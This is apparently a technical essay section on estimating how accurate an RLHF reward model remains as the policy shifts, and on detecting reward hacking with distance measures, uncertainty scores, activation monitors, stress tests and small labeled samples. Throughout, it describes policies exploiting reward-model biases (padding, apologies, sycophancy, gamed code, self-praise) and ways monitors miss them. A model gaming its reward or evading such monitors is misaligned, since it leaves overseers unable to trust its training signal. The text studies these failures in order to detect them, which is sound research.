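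If the correlation between the two models' errors stayed at 0.45, accuracy on the new pairs would be 61%. The earlier calculation gave 67% because it instead held fixed the share of each model's errors that the other also makes. Under either assumption, the fall in agreement from 78% to 74% is a reason to buy some labels. If agreement had stayed at 78%, both calculations would have given the old accuracy of 72%, even if the two models had begun to overrate the same padded style.

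## Distance measures, outlier detectors and learned error predictors

Different reward models often make the same mistakes on responses unlike any in their training data. A team can look for such responses directly by measuring how unusual the policy's outputs have become. This gives a distance or a count of outliers, so the team also needs a rule for estimating accuracy from it.

### KL divergence as a warning signal

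KL divergence is the cheapest of these measures, because many training runs already compute it for the penalty. Very different changes can produce the same value. Each of the following amounts to about 1.4 nats:

- The policy used to open a quarter of its responses with "Certainly", and now opens all of them that way.
- The policy used to solve a certain math problem a quarter of the time, and now always solves it.
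- The padded style spreads from 1 in 1,000 responses to 29% of them.

The first change is probably harmless and the second is an improvement. The third lowers reward accuracy from 75% to 67% in the simple model of quality and error.

KL divergence does put a limit on how much accuracy can change. If people's preferences stay fixed, the change can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of pairs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A pair has twice the divergence D of a single response, so

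|new accuracy − old accuracy| ≤ √D

The team could rule out a fall from 72% to 58% in this way only if the divergence were below 0.02 nats. At 1 nat, the limit on the change in accuracy is 100 points, and the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained all diverged by more than 1 nat.

A fitted curve can do better than this worst case, but fitting it requires labels. For example, Gao and colleagues' formulas can predict gold reward from KL divergence only after their constants have been fitted to gold scores.

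A larger divergence can accompany a better policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) compared a frozen reward model with one that was updated throughout the run. Policies trained with the updated model moved further from their starting point and improved more. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% with the updated reward model and 28.4% with the frozen one.

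KL divergence is an average, so it also can't show which outputs have changed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that exploits of the reward model appeared in a growing subgroup of responses rather than as a slight change in all of them. By the end, this subgroup made up 26% of outputs in a test of sycophancy, 40% in a test of length bias and 42% in a test of gamed code.

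The team can compute the log-ratio for each response separately. In the padded example, it is 5.7 for every padded response and −0.3 for every plain one, so it clearly separates the two. In a real run, many small changes in wording raise or lower each response's log-ratio, and a long response can contain hundreds of them. A high log-ratio means that training has made a response much more likely, for good or bad reasons.

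### An outlier score computed from rewards

An outlier detector gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is. LeVine and colleagues adapted one from image classification, the energy score, which for a pair of responses is

energy = −log(exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

High energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar pair. This score was chosen because it needs only the reward model's outputs, whereas many other detectors need its internal representations or training data.

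They tested it on the translated summaries described earlier. The table gives the probability that a translated pair has higher energy than an ordinary one, where 50% is chance.

| What was translated | Probability of higher energy |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% |
| Responses | 72.8% |
| Both | 77.1% |

Even in the easiest case, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 60% of the other. The score worked better on text with more random damage.

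The energy score is badly suited to policy training. In a classifier, a high output for a class means that the input resembles training examples of that class, but a reward model's output is high when a response seems good. If two responses score 1 and 0, the energy is −1.3. If training raises the scores to 4 and 3, the energy falls to −4.3, so the pair looks more familiar. The reward model's bonus for padding also lowers the energy. Tests on translated and randomly damaged text probably made the detector look better than it would on a policy's outputs, because a reward model tends to give garbled text low scores, while a policy trained against it moves toward high scores.

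### Uncertainty from the reward model's last layer

A better test of familiarity uses the reward model's embedding e, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that its last layer computes from a prompt and response. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the embedding generalizes well because it comes from pretraining on a huge amount of text. The weights are learned only from the preference data, so they are unreliable for features that were rare in it.

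Their method has two steps:

1. Build a matrix M = λI + Σ eeᵀ, where the sum runs over every response in the preference data, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant.
2. For a new response, compute the uncertainty U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b is a constant that depends on the preference data.

Suppose plain responses have the embedding (1, 0) and padded ones (0, 1), and the training data contains 1,998 plain responses and 2 padded ones. With λ = 1, M has 1,999 and 3 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is b/√1999 for a plain response and b/√3 for a padded one, about 26 times as large.

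Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward's error is with high probability at most U plus a constant. The constant doesn't matter for comparing two responses, but they don't know its value, so they can't turn U into a limit on the error.

They used a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and policy. They saved the policy's responses every 10 steps of PPO, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. On both, uncertainty rose as the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models gave similar correlations but took much more compute. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did worse, and on the summaries its disagreement correlated negatively with the error.

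These results make U a promising warning signal, but the correlation may overstate its value. The error and the uncertainty both grew during the training run, so the number of steps would also have correlated with the error. The experiment also measured errors in scores rather than in rankings.

A team that wants to monitor rankings should also adapt the formula to pairs. M counts how many padded responses were in the training data, but the labels only compare responses. If every padded response was paired with another padded one, U would be low for padding even though no label showed whether people prefer padded responses to plain ones. Replacing e with the difference between the two responses' embeddings, both in M and for the new pair, would fix this.

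Zhang, Ton and colleagues also used the uncertainty U in training, to make the policy cautious about unreliable rewards. The uncertainty of its responses stayed level instead of rising as it did under ordinary PPO, and the policy avoided the decline in gold reward. But U is no longer an independent check once it is used in training, just as a second reward model isn't once it is added to the reward. Level uncertainty could mean that the reward is reliable, or that the policy has found errors in directions where U is low.

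### Hidden states that separate exploits from normal responses

Unusual responses can be excellent, so several groups have looked for internal signs of exploitation. Huang and colleagues used the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each token. For 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, with eight of each in a group. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

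The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting responses and 0.75 between two normal ones, but only 0.45 between an exploiting response and a normal one. Exploiting and normal responses are therefore easy to tell apart once someone has labeled them. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a boundary fitted to one kind of exploit would detect another. They found that the hidden states for the same response differed considerably between training steps, so a boundary fitted at one checkpoint may not suit the next.

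The updated reward model takes these hidden states as an extra input. It uses its own judgments as labels, treating its highest-scored response to each prompt as better than its lowest-scored one. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. That is a surprisingly large gain without new human labels, but it doesn't show that the method corrects confident errors on the policy's own responses. If the reward model scores a padded response highest, that response will be labeled as the better one.

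*Adversarial Reward Auditing* examined the reward model's internal representations. Among responses with a reward above 0.85, it counted 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses in the sycophancy test, 109 and 10 for length bias, and 303 and 2 for gamed code. The two groups had overlapping rewards, so no cutoff on the score could separate them, but they separated clearly along one direction in the representations. The code result depends on only two genuine responses, and a detector that called every response an exploit would have been right 99% of the time there.

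*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for reward hacking while a model is writing a response. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then recorded both copies' activations. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, and a classifier uses these features to estimate the probability that a response involves reward hacking. The method needs no labels from the run it monitors, but the classifier is trained on a collection of known hacks, so it has no examples of new ones.

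### Fitting accuracy to earlier shifts

Estimating accuracy from a statistic such as average uncertainty requires fitting a relationship between the two. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A team collects labeled datasets that differ from the training data in various ways and computes a set of shift statistics and the model's accuracy for each one. It then fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the statistics and applies it to the unlabeled data.

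Suppose the team in the running example has labeled pairs from three earlier checkpoints. Average uncertainty was 10%, 20% and 30% above its original level, and accuracy was 71%, 70% and 69%. At the new checkpoint, uncertainty is 50% above its original level, so a straight line fitted to the earlier results predicts 67% accuracy. But if the earlier drops in accuracy came from near ties and the latest rise in uncertainty comes from padding, there is no reason to expect the same trend, and accuracy could be 58%.

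Such a regression normally works for only one model. Pham and colleagues' method, MetaEvaluator, learns from a pool of models whose accuracy under many shifts is known. The models share one evaluator, and each has its own context vector, a short list of numbers that describes how the model behaves. For a new model, the method mainly has to adapt the context vector.

They applied it to image classifiers and to models that turn questions into database queries, and reported estimates close to the models' true performance. The equivalent for preferences would be a pool of reward models whose accuracy has been measured on the outputs of many policies. Someone would have to pay for those labels once, and teams with new reward models could then reuse them.

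The choice of shifts matters as much as the number of models. For images, Pham and colleagues generated shifts with five families of edits, such as changes of lighting or background, and discarded any image that no longer showed the right object. For preferences, the shifts would have to include the outputs of policies trained against the pool's reward models, including some policies that had gone wrong.

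### Predicting errors and controlling false alarms

Instead of summarizing a whole dataset, a second model can predict whether the first is wrong on each example. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, build an alarm from such predictions, which is meant to respond only to shifts that increase error. Adapted to a reward model, it works as follows:

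1. Train an error predictor on some of the old labeled pairs.
2. On other old labeled pairs, choose a threshold above which the predictor flags a pair as probably misranked. The threshold should catch as many errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags below a limit, such as 20%.
3. Count the flags on new pairs, and raise an alarm when they imply that the error rate has risen.

The third step rests on a short argument. The new error rate is at least the share of new pairs that are both flagged and wrong, which equals the share flagged minus the share flagged but right. The team can count the first of these. It can't count the second without labels, so the method assumes that this share is no larger than it was on the old pairs. Then

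new error rate ≥ share of new pairs flagged − share of old pairs flagged but right

The method also allows repeated checking. If a team runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 checkpoints, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Amoukou and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a margin of error that holds at all times simultaneously, so the false-alarm limit applies to the entire run. One drawback is that the test tracks the average error since monitoring began. Ten checkpoints at 72% accuracy followed by one at 58% still average almost 71%.

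The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error on tables of house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records, but the flags were still useful. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the alarm detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The test used US census data, with income classifiers trained in one state and applied to other states in several years. The method caught 48% of harmful shifts, but only about 2% of its alarms were false. The assumption behind the guarantee held in about half of cases, and when it failed, it was often by less than one percentage point.

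The excess is likely to be larger with preference pairs. In the earlier example with two kinds of pairs, 50 of the 1,000 old pairs compared a padded response with a plain one, and the reward model misranked 33 of them. Suppose the error predictor flags exactly these 50 old pairs, 17 of which the reward model ranked correctly, and 400 of the new pairs. Ignoring sampling error, the formula gives a new error rate of at least 40% − 1.7%, or about 38%, compared with 28% before.

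The alarm is correct, since the true error rate is now 42%, but the assumption behind it is badly wrong. If the reward model still ranks 34% of the flagged pairs correctly, 136 of the new pairs are flagged but ranked correctly, not the assumed 17. The team would get the same alarm if people liked the new policy's padding and the reward model ranked all 400 flagged pairs correctly, even though its accuracy would then have risen to 84%.

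Predicting errors also loses much of its advantage when there are only two responses to choose from. Amoukou and colleagues point out that recognizing the cases a model handles badly can be easier than finding the right answers. For a preference pair, these are the same task. If a predictor can find pairs that the reward model gets wrong more than half the time, the team can improve the reward model by reversing its ranking on those pairs. To keep false flags to 20% of all flags, the predictor must find pairs that the reward model gets wrong at least 80% of the time. If the reward model has already learned all it can from the labels, the predictor can at best flag near ties, and about half of those flags will be wrong.

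The experiment on celebrity photographs shows the kind of case where the method works well. The classifier did badly on blond men, and the shift made them more common. The labeled data for the error predictor was a random sample of the same collection, so it already contained blond men. For a reward model, that corresponds to a weakness that is rare but present in the old pairs. If no old pair contains the padded style, the predictor has no examples from which to learn to flag it, and the alarm may not go off.

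### Error predictors on unfamiliar data

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) show how quickly learned error predictors can fail. They trained more than 2,000 probes, small models that predict from a language model's internal states whether its answer is correct. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved when they rejected those it rated least reliable. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The table shows results for probes of Llama-3.1-8B.

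| Training data for the probe | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, top layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

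A top-layer probe did almost as well as a middle-layer probe on familiar data but fell below chance in two of the unfamiliar settings. A team that validated its error predictor only on familiar pairs could easily choose the wrong probe.

The trained probes often did worse than the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, which requires no training. For short answers, this probability scored 0.57, and only one of the 11 probing methods beat it on unfamiliar data, in one setting, with a score of 0.59. For long answers, the probability was no better than chance. The short-answer result is a reason to keep the size of the reward gap, the closest equivalent for a reward model, as a baseline for any learned predictor.

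Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still did well, so the internal states still contained information about errors, but the relationship between the states and correctness had changed. The results also depended on how answers were graded. In the last setting of the table, the middle-layer probe kept 66% of its score on short answers when a language model was the judge, compared with 51% under the main measure. These probes predict errors in a language model's own answers, and no policy was trained to exploit them, so the figures don't transfer directly to reward models.

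### Stress tests

When the true objective is measurable, a monitor can compare it with the reward directly. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) did this for games, simulated robots and other small environments in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. One of their six detectors raises a flag when the correlation between the reward and the true objective drops by more than 0.5. A team without labels can't compute this correlation because it has no measurements of the true objective. On 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, 78% of the episodes flagged by the six detectors together were real cases of hacking (precision), and the detectors caught 82% of all real cases (recall).

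In an evaluator stress test, the team edits a response in a way that shouldn't change its quality, then checks whether the reward model's score changes. The team might remove padding, turn a list into a paragraph, or add a polite closing sentence. If removing padding lowers the score by 3 on average, that is the bonus the reward model gives to padding.

These tests also put a limit on accuracy. Suppose an edit to one response reverses the reward model's choice in a pair. If the edit left quality unchanged, the same response is truly better before and after, so exactly one of the two choices is wrong. When a share f of pairs reverse,

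error rate before the edit + error rate after the edit ≥ f

In the simple model's case where every pair has one padded response, removing the padding reverses about 43% of the choices. The error rates, 44% before and 25% after, add up to 69%, which is 26 points above the lower limit of 43% set by the reversals. The difference comes from the 13% of pairs that the reward model misranks both times, which count in both error rates but which the test can't detect. A reversal also doesn't show which of the two choices was wrong.

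The test replaces labels on individual pairs with one judgment about a type of edit, and that judgment can be mistaken. In world A, people like padding, so the reward model is right to lower the score when an edit removes the padding. Edits can also have side effects. A language model asked to shorten a response may drop a useful caveat, and a clumsy edit may produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. People should therefore check a sample of the edited responses.

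Stress tests are best at exposing a dependence on style that someone already suspects. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Someone who suspected the problem could probably have exposed it before training began by adding an apology to a hundred good responses.

The reverse test is to make an edit that should matter and check whether the reward model's output changes. When LeVine and colleagues corrupted the words in prompts, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than expected. A reward model that ranks summaries almost as well when the source text is unreadable can't be comparing the summaries closely with that text.

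Errors about content are much harder to test this way. If a policy learns to make false claims that sound authoritative, no neutral edit can remove the falsehood, because correcting it changes the quality of the response. The team could insert known errors and check that the score falls, but these may be cruder than the ones the policy has learned. Near ties are also hard to interpret, because almost any edit can reverse a choice when the score gap is close to zero, so many reversals reflect noise rather than a bias.

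The other signals can help the team decide what to edit. If responses with high uncertainty or a large log-ratio tend to share a feature, such as a new kind of opening paragraph, the team can remove that feature and measure how much the score drops. Labelers are still needed to determine whether people value the feature, but a few dozen pairs may be enough because the question is about only one feature.

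## Testing an estimator, and what a few labels add

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of agreement-on-the-line, a disagreement bound, difference of confidences or average thresholded confidence on a reward model across the checkpoints of a training run. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama knew of no earlier use of shift-adaptation methods against overoptimization when they published *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in July 2025, and their own method doesn't estimate accuracy. A team that wants to rely on one of these estimators therefore has to run its own test or buy labels.

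### The nearest thing to a test

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes closest. It compares the math judge's average probability with the policy's true accuracy, which in effect tests average confidence, though on single answers instead of pairs. The estimate stayed 4 to 6 points too low throughout, so difference of confidences would have been off by at most 2 points if the team had labeled answers from the start of the run. The estimate from the paper's less calibrated judge was 9 to 13 points too low, so the error would have been at most 4 points.

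This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the policy's accuracy changed so little that guessing no change might have done nearly as well. In the run on hard problems, where the judge was overconfident, it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. It was therefore probably overconfident from the start, and if so, labels from the first checkpoint would have revealed this.

### Building a run with known answers

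A proper test needs a run in which the true accuracy is available at every checkpoint, either from a gold reward model or from tasks with an answer key. It could go as follows:

1. Train several policies, including some that go wrong and some that stay healthy, and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
2. At each checkpoint, sample two responses to each of several thousand prompts from the policy's own training set. As Razin and colleagues point out, these are the only prompts on which the reward model affects the policy, so accuracy on a benchmark's prompts may mislead.
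3. Compute the true accuracy from the gold model or the answer key. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about half a point.
4. Run the estimator on the old labeled pairs and the new unlabeled ones, with every threshold and feature fixed before anyone looks at a new label.

The gold model has to be more accurate than the reward model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader can rank models more accurate than itself in reverse order. Suppose a gold model is right on 70 of 100 pairs. One reward model is right on those 70 and 10 more, and another is right on the same 70 and 20 more. The first disagrees with the gold model on 10 pairs and the second on 20, so the better reward model looks worse.

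On tasks with an answer key, only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer have a true ranking. As the policy improves, different problems produce such pairs, so the reward model's accuracy can change just because the mix of problems has changed. The team should also report accuracy on a fixed set of problems.

The definition of accuracy also matters. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies rewards based on majority voting, where an answer scores 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. It defines reward accuracy as the share of responses whose reward matches the answer key's. Suppose three of eight answers share the same mistake, one is correct, and the other four are wrong in different ways. The reward matches the answer key's only for the last four, so accuracy by this definition is 50%. But of the seven pairs of a correct and a wrong answer,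 the reward misranks three and ties four, so pairwise accuracy is 29% if ties count as half.

For open-ended tasks, researchers can build the error into the reward, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A language model scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They treat the score without the bonus as the truth. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, four features on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began later when the feature was negatively associated with success on the task in the first 60 steps.

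These runs would be good for testing estimators, because the bonus works just like the padded style in the running example and two of the runs stayed free of hacking. But they are easier than real runs, because each contains a single added bias that a judge can recognize, and the rubric judge's own biases count as true quality.

### Scoring the estimates

A single measure of success can be misleading. The invented figures below show, in percent, the true accuracy at six checkpoints and four sets of estimates of it. The gold score peaks at step 400, and the team raises an alarm when an estimate falls below 67%, 5 points below the old accuracy.

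| | Steps 100 to 600 | Average error | Rank correlation | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 73, 74, 71, 66, 61, 58 | – | – | Step 400 |
| Old accuracy, unchanged | 72, 72, 72, 72, 72, 72 | 5.8 | None | Never |
| Estimate that rises with reward gaps | 74, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79 | 9.3 | −0.94 | Never |
| Estimate with a constant bias | 81, 82, 79, 74, 69, 66 | 8.0 | 1.00 | Step 600 |
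| Noisy estimate | 69, 77, 66, 70, 57, 61 | 3.8 | 0.77 | Step 300 |

Repeating the old accuracy gives a smaller average error than two of the estimators, so every test should include it as a baseline, even though it can never trigger an alarm. The estimate with a constant bias ranks the checkpoints perfectly but triggers an alarm 200 steps after the peak. Labels from one checkpoint would reveal the 8-point bias, and subtracting it would trigger the alarm earlier, at step 400. A constant correction cannot fix the estimate that rises with reward gaps.

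The value of an early warning depends on how fast quality falls after the peak. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the reward kept rising. In a science run, the score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over the same steps. Waiting until step 500 for an alarm would have been a minor problem in the first run but a serious failure in the second. A test should therefore record how far the gold score has fallen by the time of the alarm, as well as how many steps have passed since the peak.

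Wang and colleagues scored each detector by how many steps its alarm was from the start of exploitation. Their best detector, a language model agent that searches the training logs for changes between early and late responses, was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A general coding agent raised an alarm about self-praise at step 158 of a run where exploitation began at step 460. An alarm 302 steps late would get the same score, although an early alarm wastes a good run and a late one lets exploitation ruin the policy. The comparison left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

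Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *EvalStop* why that rate matters. They simulated training jobs on a shared computing cluster, where 60% of the RLHF runs went bad. A rule that stopped runs at the halfway point saved the most computation of any method and halted every bad run, but it also halted 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two consecutive declines in an evaluation score halted 99.3% of the bad runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. The second rule requires an evaluation of true quality, which a team without labels lacks. The simulated curves were also probably cleaner than real ones.

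In the same simulation, evaluating checkpoints every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating them every 30% saved less than 1%.

Estimating a false-alarm rate also takes many runs, because checkpoints from the same run aren't independent. If an estimator raises no alarm in 20 healthy runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit).

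### Flags for kinds of prompt or response

A team may care more about whether an estimator can find where the reward model is less accurate, such as on coding prompts or very long answers. To test this, the team can choose the groups in advance, compute the reward model's true accuracy on each group at every checkpoint, and call a group failing if that accuracy is below a limit such as 60%. It can then count how many of the groups the estimator flags are failing, and how many of the failing groups the estimator flags.

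Groups that were already weak on the old pairs make this test too easy, because the team could identify them from the old results without an estimator. Groups that were fine at the start and failed later are the informative cases. The team also has to allow for chance, since with 20 healthy groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect one false flag per checkpoint.

When a group contains few labelled pairs, even the accuracy measured from those labels is uncertain. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models' choices with people's choices on prompts from real users. The public model chose the response people preferred in 70.8% of 120 mathematics pairs, 57.3% of 195 coding pairs, 65.5% of 200 miscellaneous pairs and 59.6% of 376 general pairs. The difference between mathematics and coding is about 2.5 standard errors and is probably real. The 6-point difference between miscellaneous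 and general prompts could easily be noise.

These figures also show that both reward models did best on mathematics, which is one reason not to assume that success there will extend to open-ended writing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* finds that many reward models still perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

Calibration doesn't always carry over, even between tasks with answer keys. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted its judge's probabilities on mathematics, then measured a calibration error of 0.048 there and 0.142 on code. When the judge's original probability was above 90%, it was right 87% of the time on mathematics and 74% on code. Refitting with 100 labeled code answers reduced the error on code to 0.090.

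Writing differs from both in more basic ways. Presentation is part of an essay's quality, and a reward model can easily overrate it. Two essays can also be nearly tied in true quality, unlike pairs from checkable tasks, where one answer is right and the other is wrong. True quality is also less certain for writing. The two outside reward models that Afrin and Shihab compared ranked open-ended responses in somewhat opposite orders. A team should therefore repeat a test on writing with a second gold model and buy human labels for at least a few checkpoints.

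### How many labels a direct check needs

Labeling a random sample of the new pairs avoids most of these problems. Suppose the team wants to detect a fall from an old accuracy p₀ to a new accuracy p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of labels is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constants are the points on a normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. For a fall from 72% to 65%, the numerator is 0.739 + 0.401 = 1.140. Dividing by 0.07 gives 16.3, and squaring that gives about 265 labels.

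Noisy labels make a fall in accuracy look smaller, so more labels are needed to detect it. If each label has a 16% chance of being wrong, the rate that fits the InstructGPT labelers' agreement, a fall from 72% to 65% appears as a fall from 65.0% to 60.2%.

| True accuracy falls from 72% to | Error-free labels | Labels with 16% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,160 | 7,650 |
| 65% | 265 | 630 |
| 58% | 68 | 160 |

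The calculation treats the old 72% as exact, but that figure is an estimate from 1,000 pairs. Allowing for its sampling error raises the 265 to about 360.

To estimate accuracy rather than test whether it has fallen, the team needs the margin of error. With 400 labels and an accuracy of 60%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 4.8 percentage points in either direction.

In the running example, 68 error-free labels would therefore usually be enough to detect a fall to 58%. If a careful comparison takes three minutes, that is about three and a half hours of work. Smaller falls take more labels to detect. A 7-point fall would take 265 labels at each checkpoint, or 5,300 across 20 checkpoints, which is more than five times as many as the team had to begin with.

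### Correcting an estimate with a small labeled sample

New labels can also correct a label-free estimate. They should be for pairs sampled from the current checkpoint, because a correction learned on old pairs may no longer apply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most methods for correcting a judge's errors assume that the labeled data and the new data have the same distribution.

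In the running example, the accuracy estimate depends heavily on which rates from the old pairs still hold on the new ones. On the old pairs, the first reward model was right in 78% of the cases where the second agreed with it and in 50% of the cases where the second disagreed. If those rates still hold, 74% agreement on the new pairs implies that the first model's accuracy there is 71%. On the same old pairs, the second model agreed with 85% of the first model's correct rankings and 61% of its wrong ones. If these rates hold instead, the same 74% agreement implies an accuracy of 55%. Only labels on the new pairs can show which estimate is closer.

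*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns against the first assumption when the share of correct answers changes. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the second is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct and not on other properties of the model being evaluated. When that condition fails, using one labeled set to compare two models, such as two checkpoints, can give a confident estimate that accuracy fell when it actually rose.

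Prediction-powered inference uses new labels to avoid both assumptions. Let s be 1 if the reward model ranks a pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let g be a guess at s that needs no label, such as whether a second model agrees. Then

estimated accuracy = average of g over the unlabeled pairs + average of (s − g) over the labeled pairs

Suppose the team labels 200 of the 1,000 new pairs at random. The two models agree on 74% of the other 800. Among the labeled pairs, they agree on 77%, and the first model is right on 60%. The correction is 60 − 77 = −17 points, so the estimate is 74 − 17 = 57%. The estimate is right on average even if agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, because the correction measures the bias on the same kind of pairs.

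Bad guesses do add noise. With n labeled and N unlabeled pairs, the variance is Var(g)/N + Var(s − g)/n. If the true accuracy is 58%, the standard error here is 4.7 points, while the 200 labels alone would give 3.5. The team would have done better to ignore the second model. The remedy is to multiply g by a weight,

λ = Cov(s, g) / ((1 + n/N) Var(g))

which makes the variance as small as possible and never larger than with labels alone. In this example λ is 0.09, and the 200 labels become worth about 201. The second model contributes almost nothing because it shares so many of the first model's errors that its agreement hardly depends on whether the first is right. An outside model that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the reward model's, would make the 200 labels worth about 279.

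*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives another way to combine a small labeled sample with many judge verdicts. It finds the most likely error rate, assuming that the judge's own error rate stays within stated limits. This can use the labels more efficiently if the limits are correct, but a policy that has learned to fool the judge may push the judge's error rate outside them.

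### How much a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

The reason is simplest for two-way choices, where exactly one of the judge and the reward model is right when they disagree. If the judge is no more accurate overall, it is right in at most half of those cases, so a disagreement means at most a 50% chance that the reward model is wrong. If both models are right 72% of the time, an estimate from 100 labels and the judge's choices can be as precise as one from at most 144 labels alone, and only if the models never make the same mistake. If both are right 58% of the time, the limit is 116.

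In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The exceptions were leading models judging much weaker ones. The same gap can occur in RLHF, where the reward model is often small. With an independent judge that is right on 95% of pairs and a reward model that is right on 72%, 100 labels could give an estimate as precise as about 440 labels would without the judge. But a team with such a judge should first consider whether it is practical to train the policy against the judge.

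### Checking as labels arrive

A team may prefer to label a few pairs at each checkpoint and stop the run as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The ordinary test above doesn't allow this, because repeated checks multiply the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a test that does in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*:

1. Compute an upper limit on the reward model's old error rate from the old labels.
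2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 points, for increases that don't matter.
3. After each new label, or each small batch, update a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. This limit must hold at all times simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even while the policy keeps changing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) contrast this with label-free sequential tests, which depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

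Strong guarantees require more labels. In the running example, the old error rate is 28%, and Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, gives an upper limit of 32.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower limit on the new error rate has to exceed 37.3%. If the new error rate is 42%, a single check using the same inequality requires about 830 labels, and a limit that holds at all times requires more. With zero tolerance, the single check requires only about 200. Tighter bounds exist for error rates near zero, but they help little at 42%.

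Like the label-free alarm, this test is slow to detect a late decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This approach controls the average time until a false alarm, but no longer guarantees that one will probably never occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related procedure, the expected detection delay is shorter when error rises more.

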